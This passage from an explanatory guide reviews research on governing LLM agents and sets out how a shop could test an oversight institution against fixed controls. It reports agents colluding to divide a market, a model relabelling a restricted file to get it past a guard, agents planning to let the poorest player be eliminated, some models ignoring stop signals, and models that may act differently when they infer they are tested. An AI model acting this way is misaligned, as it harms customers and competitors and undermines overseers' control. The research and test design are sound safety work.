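In each round, a program called the Oracle checks the public record for four signs: firms that change output in step, outputs that stay unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model. If the signs are strong enough, the rules in the file select a change of status. A second program, the Controller, checks that the file permits this change, applies the penalty and logs it. Both firms' next prompts give their current status and explain how to recover. The system alters the quantities a firm chooses only during a suspension.

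The researchers give a condition under which sanctions should deter a firm that cares only about profit:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, which is $178 in the example. If a firm would lose $600 when caught, the probability of being caught has to be at least about 30 per cent.

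### What the fines achieved

The experiment compared three conditions: the governance graph, a written ban on collusion in each firm's prompt, and no governance. Each condition had 90 runs, divided equally among three models and the three possible pairs of them. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing the concentration and specialisation of production with the competitive result. Dividing the market completely, as in the example, would count as severe.

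| Result | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion (score 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The average score fell under the graph in all six model combinations. The written ban did not reliably lower it. With the ban, the average fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

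The graph worked more by correcting violations than by preventing them. It issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning, fine or suspension. Even large fines didn't always change a firm's behaviour. In a notice from round 25 reproduced in the paper, a firm faces a penalty of 100 per cent of its profit, has already paid more than $3,000, and still has no clean round towards recovery.

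It is also unclear which part of the system helped. The governed firms received fines, regular status updates and advice to make both products, all at once. The researchers chose the size of the fines and credits after trying several versions, so a written ban developed with the same care might have done better.

The Oracle also penalised firms for concentration and specialisation, the same two things the score measured. Suppose both firms in the example make 15 units of each product. The price is still $70 and each firm earns $750, more than in competition, but the score is zero because production is evenly spread. The Oracle checks separately for outputs that stay this similar, so it might still have caught them. Total profit was 16 per cent lower with the graph than with no governance, which suggests more competition, although the fines may explain part of the fall.

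### The limit that nobody tested

None of the three conditions used an executable limit without sanctions, so the experiment can't show whether fines work better than a fixed check. Such a limit is hard to write for collusion. Suppose the market's software rejected any round in which one firm supplied more than 65 per cent of a product. In the example, the cheaper producer's competitive share is 64 per cent, so the rule would allow competition and stop a complete division of the market. But if the rival's cost were $55 instead of $50, the cheaper producer's competitive share would be 71 per cent, and the rule would block fair competition. The firms could also collude and still pass the check by making 15 units of each product.

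A rule requiring enough total output would prevent this, but writing it requires knowing the firms' costs and the customers' demand. Those figures are available in a simulation, but a regulator or marketplace usually doesn't have them.

Other experiments suggest ways to reduce collusion without penalties. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices fell substantially when one agent couldn't see its competitor's past prices, and increasing the number of agents from two to five prevented coordination during the experiment. Typed IAM can enforce that data restriction, although it won't help where prices are public. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) found that a warning in the prompt did not reliably bring prices down to the competitive level. Financial penalties worked better, and adding another active seller lowered prices most.

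### The POLIS study

A written rule had little effect in *Institutional AI* but worked much better in a later preprint, *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), the first from a research programme called POLIS. In that study, a language model plans a task for an organisation called Alpha, using a restricted file. It can give the work to a specialist at Alpha or at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only after approval or, in some cases, after an authorised procedure removes the sensitive content.

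The external specialist earns the planner 10 points. The internal route earns 10, 8, 5 or 2, depending on how much pressure the test applies, and sending the file to Beta with approval earns 9. Breaking the rule therefore never gains more than one point over asking. The tests cover six fields of work, such as law and finance, with four levels of pressure and four types of situation. That gives 96 cases, and four models each tried every case under each of six treatments:

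| Treatment | What the planner is told | Violations in 384 episodes | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | Nothing about the restriction | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | A brief version of the rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | The rule, and that summarising or relabelling a file does not lift it | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule with the original permission | The detailed rule and the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
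| Local guard | A program checks the file's current permission | 22 | 358 |
| Provenance guard | A program checks the file's original permission | 0 | 367 |

The planner had not been told the rule, so the 46 violations without an institution were not disobedience. They became more common as pressure increased, from none when the internal route was worth 10 points to 20.8 per cent of episodes when it was worth 2.

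All 22 failures of the local guard came from a weakness deliberately included in the test. In a quarter of the cases, an ordinary change to the file, such as a new label, could switch its current permission to "allowed" while the original restriction still applied. In one such episode, DeepSeek V3.2 relabelled the file and sent it to Beta, and the guard let it through. DeepSeek accounted for 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral Small 4 for the other four. The other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini, had none.

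The provenance guard ignores such changes unless they come with approval or the authorised procedure. It applies the same original restriction that the test uses to identify violations, so its zero violations follow from the design. The planner's behaviour after a refusal is more informative. The planner attempted a violation in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt. The planner could then choose again, and in 44 of the 51 it finished the task safely. With the detailed written rule, it attempted no violations.

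These results aren't a clean test of prompts against code, because the treatments differ in both the instructions and the guard. The planner with the detailed rule is told that relabelling changes nothing and that it should use an internal route or ask for approval. The planner with the local guard is told only that a program checks the current permission, which also hints at how to get past it. A clean test would give both planners the same instructions and vary only the guard, then vary the instructions with each guard in place. Abdullah X plans an experiment along these lines.

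The written rule's record of zero violations did not hold in a separate test with different wordings of the same tasks. Planners with the detailed rule broke it in 1.7 per cent of episodes, while the provenance guard still had no violations. More expensive models did not remove the local guard's weakness. In a set of difficult cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a violation past the guard in 25 per cent of episodes.

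The study's tasks are small and synthetic, with at most six actions each, and only the planner makes decisions. None of the six treatments includes fines, appeals or separate reviewers. The most successful guard is a policy check with reliable provenance, which the four controls already include.

POLIS also tested whether telling agents about a limit changes their behaviour. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and software capped each request at 30. When agents that needed less than 30 were told about the cap, more of them requested exactly 30. The number rose from 0 to 7 of 256 requests when agents served their own interests, and from 2 to 16 when they were supposed to maximise the group's benefit. Both figures fell to zero when the agents were also told to request only what they needed. The effect is small, but the shop should check whether telling workers about the $500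 limit leads them to offer larger refunds.

### Changing one rule at a time

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) uses a stricter method. It changes one rule while keeping the agents, their goals and the task the same, and attributes any difference in behaviour to that rule.

The test is a game for three agents who divide 12 units of resources between them. They have three rounds to contribute enough to reach a shared target. If they fall short, a rule determines who is eliminated, and if they still haven't reached the target at the end, everyone left is eliminated. Chen combined 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 targets, which gave 228 situations. Seven models played 33,924 games under five rules. The table shows the average share of agents eliminated for four of the models:

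| Who is eliminated after a shortfall | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end, then everyone | 41% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| A random agent | 16% | 40% | 9% | 21% |
| The agent that most vote against | 18% | 76% | 8% | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 15% | 46% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 22% | 58% |

For each of the seven models, changing only the rule moved the share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points. No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. An organization that relies on sanctions therefore has to test them again whenever it changes models. The safety argument for a runtime assurance monitor, by contrast, doesn't depend on which model controls the system.

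The rule that eliminates the poorest agent was not clearly the safest in any situation for any model. It gives the other agents a reason to let the group fail. Suppose the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents can reach the target without the poorest, but they can also contribute nothing in the first round, let the poorest be eliminated, and contribute later. One agent stated this plan: "I ensure A remains the strictly poorest participant and is eliminated."

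Chen then removed the sentence stating that the poorest agent would lose, without changing how the rule worked. In one-round games, the rate at which GPT-5.1 eliminated the poorest agent fell from 81 to 22 per cent. In three-round games, it fell only from 87 to 65 per cent, because the agents could work out the rule from the first elimination.

A badly designed sanction can therefore cause harm that would not otherwise occur. If the shop suspended its slowest worker whenever the team overspent, other workers who benefited from the suspension would have a reason to overspend. Chen's game exaggerates this danger because the agents could not communicate and were told to survive and become the richest. When they had a cooperative goal instead, the poorest agent was eliminated in 68 per cent of the three-round games. All five rules also take effect after a failure, so the study does not compare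 sanctions with a check that would prevent the failure.

*Artificial Institutions* (2026) supports the broader point that rules matter. In a small market experiment with four model families, changing only the trading rules changed prices, efficiency and how buyers and sellers shared the gains.

### Separating powers among agents

Several proposals divide authority between agents, software and people, as a constitution divides it between branches of government. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a working paper from the NetX Foundation, Ruan (2026) argues that no single agent should plan, carry out and judge the same work. In Ruan's design, one branch sets the rules for a task, a second does the work within them, and a third verifies the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. Disputes go to a separate judicial body. Ruan illustrates the design with international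 payments but does not test it on a live system. NetX plans a blockchain token for the agent economy it describes, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

*AgentCity* develops this into a detailed system in which agents write the rules for their own tasks as smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. A new rule goes through these steps:

1. An agent proposes how to divide up a task, with at least five sponsors.
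2. Agents discuss the proposal for up to three rounds, after seeing evidence about past performance.
3. They vote by ranking the options, and at least 60 per cent must take part.
4. Software rejects any proposal that exceeds its budget, needs unavailable skills, mixes the branches' powers or has inconsistent dependencies.
5. A system agent enters the approved terms into a standard contract, and a program confirms that the contract matches what the agents approved.

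Other agents then bid for the work. Agents must commit to a record of what they did before anyone judges the result, so they can't invent one later. Software freezes suspicious work, and a panel of at least five people can order penalties. Every agent has a human owner who has put down a deposit and loses money if the agent misbehaves. This is how the system tries to influence agents that no single company controls.

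Much of its protection still comes from fixed checks. Ruan and Zhang describe a rule that violates the constitution as "impossible, not merely punishable", because the software in step 4 rejects it. Fines and reputation cover conduct that the checks cannot define. Salfeld-Nebgen's attestation model is similar. Independent services vouch for the facts, but an ordinary policy check makes the decision.

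Separation fails if the branches can work together or depend on the same false information. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), agents propose actions and a deterministic policy engine decides on them. An agent can't change the policy, because that takes two people, but it may still falsify the facts that the engine uses. Agents can also defeat a separation of duties by approving one another's requests, a weakness that Jing notes from earlier work. *AgentCity* checks for groups of agents that vote too much alike, but it is not guaranteed to detect groups that stay below its thresholds. It also assumes that the system agents running its procedures can be trusted.

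Ruan and Zhang's planned experiment would help separate the effects of fixed checks and incentives. It would compare four versions of the same simulated economy: no rules, rules in prompts, contracts enforced by software, and contracts with rewards, penalties and simulated human judges. The difference between the last two would measure what incentives and adjudication add when software already enforces the rules, a comparison that *Institutional AI* lacks. The plan has 200 agents and ten runs of each version, which is enough to reliably detect only very large differences.

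## Testing an institutional design against the four controls

Suppose someone proposes an institution to the shop, with reviewer agents, appeals, and budget cuts and suspensions for workers that break a rule. To find out what this adds to the four controls, the shop can run its agents in four test arms: with neither the controls nor the institution, with only the controls, with only the institution, and with both. Agents in the two arms without the controls will pay forbidden refunds, so the test needs a copy of the shop's system with a dummy payment provider.

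### Separating the institution into parts

Some parts of an institution are already controls, and the shop should identify them before it assigns anything to an arm.

| Part | Example in the shop | Already one of the four controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The written refund rule | No, but every arm gets it |
| Information | A notice of a worker's status and penalties | No |
| Enforcement | A reviewer must approve a refund before the shop pays it | Yes, an interlock |
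| Enforcement | Reviewers check a sample of refunds after payment | No |
| Sanction | A smaller budget after a violation | The budget cap is a control, but the decision to lower it is not |
| Sanction | Suspension | Rejecting the worker's calls is a control, but the decision to suspend is not |
| Appeal | A person hears Ann's complaint about a refusal | No |

A "suspension" can be a request that the agent stop or a block on its actions. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of runs when signalled to and GPT-4o-mini never did, while software that intercepted the agents' calls stopped all 120 runs by construction. In the table, a suspension that is only a message to the worker would count as information.

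The institution-only arm keeps the software that carries out penalties, because the test would be unfair if penalties were never enforced. It leaves out every check that would stop a worker in good standing from issuing a forbidden refund.

### Building the strongest controls

The people who build the controls should have as much time, information and practice material as those who design the institution. They should also try to write checks for harms that seem to need an institution. For example, a shared record of what each customer has received for an order would let software refuse a replacement kettle after a full refund. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) offers one model for a strong controls arm, in which the data owner sets the maximum permission and each agent's policy can only narrow it.

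A baseline can be weak by accident, and an institution could then beat it without being well designed. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports 2,160 simulated customer service conversations for an airline and a shop. Without gates, agents made forbidden database changes in 11.1 per cent of conversations. Adding gates that checked evidence, requested corrections or stopped the conversation did not significantly reduce that rate. In the cases Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because the summary they received omitted facts such as the order's status and the customer's authentication.

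*guardscope* (2026) sends a forbidden action before each run and starts the run only if the guard denies it. The shop should do the same, and also send a legitimate action that the guard must allow. This second test would have exposed the fault in Im's gates.

The institution also needs good evidence, so reviewers should get structured logs. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a check after the event found 63.6 per cent of policy violations, or 79.8 per cent when agents recorded the relevant facts in a structured form. Under the deterrence condition from the Cournot experiment, the expected loss from a penalty would have to be about 1.6 times the gain from cheating at the first detection rate and 1.25 times at the second.

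### Keeping the arms comparable

Every arm, including the "neither" arm, gets the same written rule, word for word. The POLIS study by Abdullah X did not give every arm the same instructions, and none of its treatments combined the detailed rule with a guard. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) put the same data policy in all four prompts of its experiment on leaks of personal data. In the shop, news of a penalty is part of the institution, but advice on how to comply goes in every arm.

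The arms must also use the same model version, settings, tools and stored facts. The shop should alternate between arms during the same days, in case the provider changes the model.

Equal attack effort means that attackers get the same time and number of attempts against each arm, and can adapt their attacks to it. An attacker who faces the controls might look for an unguarded route to the payment provider, while one who faces the institution might try to mislead a reviewer. If the shop replays attacks designed for one arm against the others, the others will look safer than they are.

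Reviewers and appeals cost money and take time, so the shop should give both arms the same budget and the same limit on delay. If the institution costs an extra 90 cents per episode, the controls arm should be allowed to spend an extra 90 cents too, perhaps on staff approval for more refunds. Otherwise the test may only show that more checking catches more mistakes.

An episode here starts with a clean record and contains a short series of customer requests, so that a penalty for one request can affect the next. For each episode, the shop records the five measures described earlier, the component that stopped each attempt, every penalty and appeal, and the cost. It must follow each episode to the end, because a violation can still occur after an attempt is blocked. In the POLIS study, the local guard blocked an attempt in 32 episodes, and eight of those still ended in a violation.

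Payment records are a better basis for scoring than a model's assessment of the conversation. Human annotators confirmed a forbidden change in 11 of Im's episodes, and the main model judge passed 10 or 11 of them, even when given the policy. A short program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. That program would accept a refund of the wrong amount, so the shop's scorer should also compare the order, amount and account with the correct answer.

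### Choosing tasks that are fair to both sides

A test of single forbidden calls favours the controls. In the *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) benchmark, a program can identify every violation from one call's arguments, the resource or the stored state. This is reasonable for testing a guard on individual calls, but reviewers who look for patterns across calls would have nothing to add.

The shop therefore needs tasks in which each action is permitted but the combined result is harmful, as when Ann is compensated twice for her kettle or competing pricing agents keep prices high.

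Tests built on a long series of repeated choices favour sanctions, because an agent can break the rule, be penalised and then improve. Among the runs with a sanction in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the first one took effect in about the fifth round on average. A test also needs tasks with a single irreversible act, such as a $5,000 payment to a thief's account, where a penalty would come too late to prevent the loss.

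Each group should include legitimate requests that resemble the forbidden ones, so that the test also measures false denials. The shop should report each group's results separately, because the overall result depends on the groups' proportions.

### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. They show the share of episodes with at least one realized violation.

| | Without the institution | With the institution |
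|---|---|---|
| Without the controls | 12% | 5% |
| With the controls | 2% | 1% |

The institution lowers the violation rate by seven percentage points on its own, but by only one when added to the four controls, because the controls already prevent most of the violations it would have prevented. An organization that already has the controls should use the one-point figure when deciding whether to add the institution.

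This is a 2×2 factorial design, which medical researchers use to test two treatments in one trial. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Kahan, Hall and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the effect of a treatment by itself, its effect when added to the other treatment, and the difference between everyone who received it and everyone who did not. In the example, the third method gives an average of 3 per cent with the institution and 7 per cent without it. This four-point gain is wrong both for a shop with the controls and for one without them.

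The institution and the controls interact: the institution reduces violations by 7 points without the controls but by only 1 point with them. This interaction is large on the difference scale, at 6 points. It almost disappears on the ratio scale, because the institution removes 58 per cent of violations by itself and 50 per cent of those that remain when the controls are in place. The shop pays for each bad refund, so the difference scale is more useful for its decision.

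*Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to choose the main comparison in advance and size the trial for it. In this test, the main comparison is between the "both" and "controls only" arms. The other two arms show whether the institution works at all and how much it overlaps with the controls.

The choice of tasks could change the one-point gain. Suppose all the violations remaining under the controls occur in tasks with a harmful combined result, which make up a quarter of the test. The controls leave a violation rate of 8 per cent in those tasks, and the institution halves it to 4 per cent. The overall gain is a quarter of four points, or one point. If such tasks made up half the test, the gain would be two points, and if the test left them out, it would be zero. The shop should weight each group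 of tasks by how often it expects such requests in real use.

### How many episodes the test needs

Let p₁ be the violation rate with the controls only and p₂ the rate with both. The standard approximation for the number of episodes in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, which limits how often the test reports a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. With rates of 2 and 1 per cent,

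n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The rule of thumb in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), 16 times the variance divided by the squared difference, gives nearly the same answer, 2,360.

The shop would need only about 245 episodes per arm to detect the institution's effect without the controls (12 against 5 per cent), but a test of that size would probably miss the effect it adds when the controls are also in place. The number of episodes required grows with the square of the precision, so halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples that number. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) similarly recommends about 9 full runs of a benchmark per agent to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

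Four arms of 2,300 episodes make 9,200 episodes. Running that many can be cheap, since the model calls for all 5,280 POLIS episodes cost about $3. The POLIS episodes were short and used mostly inexpensive models, so the shop's episodes would cost more. Writing enough different tasks is a larger difficulty.

### Repeated runs are not new tasks

Like the earlier bound for trials without a violation, this calculation assumes independent episodes, but ten runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average result is

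(τ² + s²/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the true rate differs between tasks, and s² is the average variation between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second term.

Suppose two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.2, the value that *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) uses for planning. With ten runs per task, the shop needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many episodes, or about 6,500 per arm from 650 tasks. With fewer than about 460 tasks, no number of repeats would be enough.

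These figures assume different tasks in each arm. Using the same tasks in every arm usually helps because differences in difficulty partly cancel out, and a small pilot can show how much it helps. For pass-or-fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the matched pairs whose results differ between the two arms. If the shop repeats tasks, it still has to group the repeats by task.

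*Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) warns against counting four models on three tasks as 12 independent results. Dividing one set of tasks in many ways doesn't produce new evidence either, so *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole families of related tasks.

The choice of unit of analysis can greatly change a p-value. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the institution's effect on the collusion score in two ways. A test that treated the 90 runs per condition as independent gave a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, while a test on the six model combinations gave 0.031. All six combinations had improved, so the second p-value was the smallest that test can give with six pairs (2/2⁶).

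### Other ways the test can mislead

**Rules fitted to the test.** Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried several versions of their institution, then fixed one and collected new runs for the main results. This kept lucky early runs out of the results, but the new runs used the same kind of market, so the rules may still have been fitted to it. The shop should have someone outside both design teams write the final tasks and keep them hidden until both designs are fixed.

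Testing many outcomes creates a similar problem, because one may look significant by chance. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) divides its 5 per cent significance level by 216 when it tests 216 effects. If the shop tests four kinds of violation and divides its significance level by four, it needs about 3,300 episodes per arm to detect the same one-point difference in each.

The main POLIS study used models such as GPT-4.1 Mini, which were already well behind the strongest models when the study appeared in August 2026. A newer model might attempt fewer violations or find better ways around a sanction. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) notes that results collapse with weaker models in GovSim, a simulation of shared resources that does not enforce the outcomes it scores. The shop should therefore test the model it plans to deploy. Chen recommends testing again after any change to the model, prompt,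 resources or rule.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite evidence that models can change their behaviour when they infer that they are being tested. If workers behave unusually well for this reason, the "neither" arm will have fewer violations and the test will have less to measure. The institution's result is especially uncertain because the institution, unlike a fixed check, depends on what workers choose to do. The shop can base its tasks on real conversations and compare the rate of attempts in the controls arm with the rate in its live logs. It can also test the controls by replaying fixed forbidden calls without a model, but this does not test deterrence.

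### The decision rule

Before the test, the shop should decide how large a gain would justify the institution. Suppose the institution costs 90 cents per episode and an episode with a violation costs the shop $180. The institution then pays for itself only if it lowers the share of episodes with a violation by at least half a percentage point, or one episode in 200. The shop should also set limits on lost task completion, false denials and delay.

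A statistically significant result may not meet this standard. With 2,300 independent episodes per arm and observed rates of 2 and 1 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. The institution probably has an effect, but the gain may be too small to justify using it.

A result that is not significant doesn't show that the institution is useless, either. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* describes a planned experiment that could detect differences of 8 to 10 points, but would need about three times as much data to show that two conditions were within 5 points of each other. The shop's numbers follow the same pattern:

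| What the shop wants to show | Assumed true rates | Independent episodes per arm |
|---|---|---|
| The institution helps without the controls | 12% and 5% | 245 |
| It helps on top of the controls | 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| It removes more than half a point on top of the controls | 2% and 1% | 9,300 |
| It removes less than half a point on top of the controls | 2% and 2% | 12,300 |

The shop can then decide from the confidence intervals:

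| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole interval for the institution's gain on top of the controls is above half a point, and the other costs are within their limits | Use both |
| The whole interval is below half a point, or the institution exceeds a cost limit | Use the controls alone |
| The interval includes half a point | Keep the controls alone and collect more data if the decision is worth the expense |
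| Adding the controls to the institution prevents too few violations to cover their own cost, and any remaining harm is reversible | Use the institution alone |

In the invented example, adding the controls to the institution removes four points, so the institution alone would be a poor choice unless the controls were very expensive. The institution alone might still be better for a rule no program can check, such as whether a worker treated a customer fairly.

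The shop should also apply the rule to each group of tasks, if each group is large enough. If the whole gain comes from refunds combined with replacements, reviewers need to examine only those cases. The shop can also remove the fines, reviewers or appeals one at a time to see which one produced the gain. If reviewers mostly catch one pattern that a program could recognise, the shop should add a check for it to the controls and rerun the comparison.
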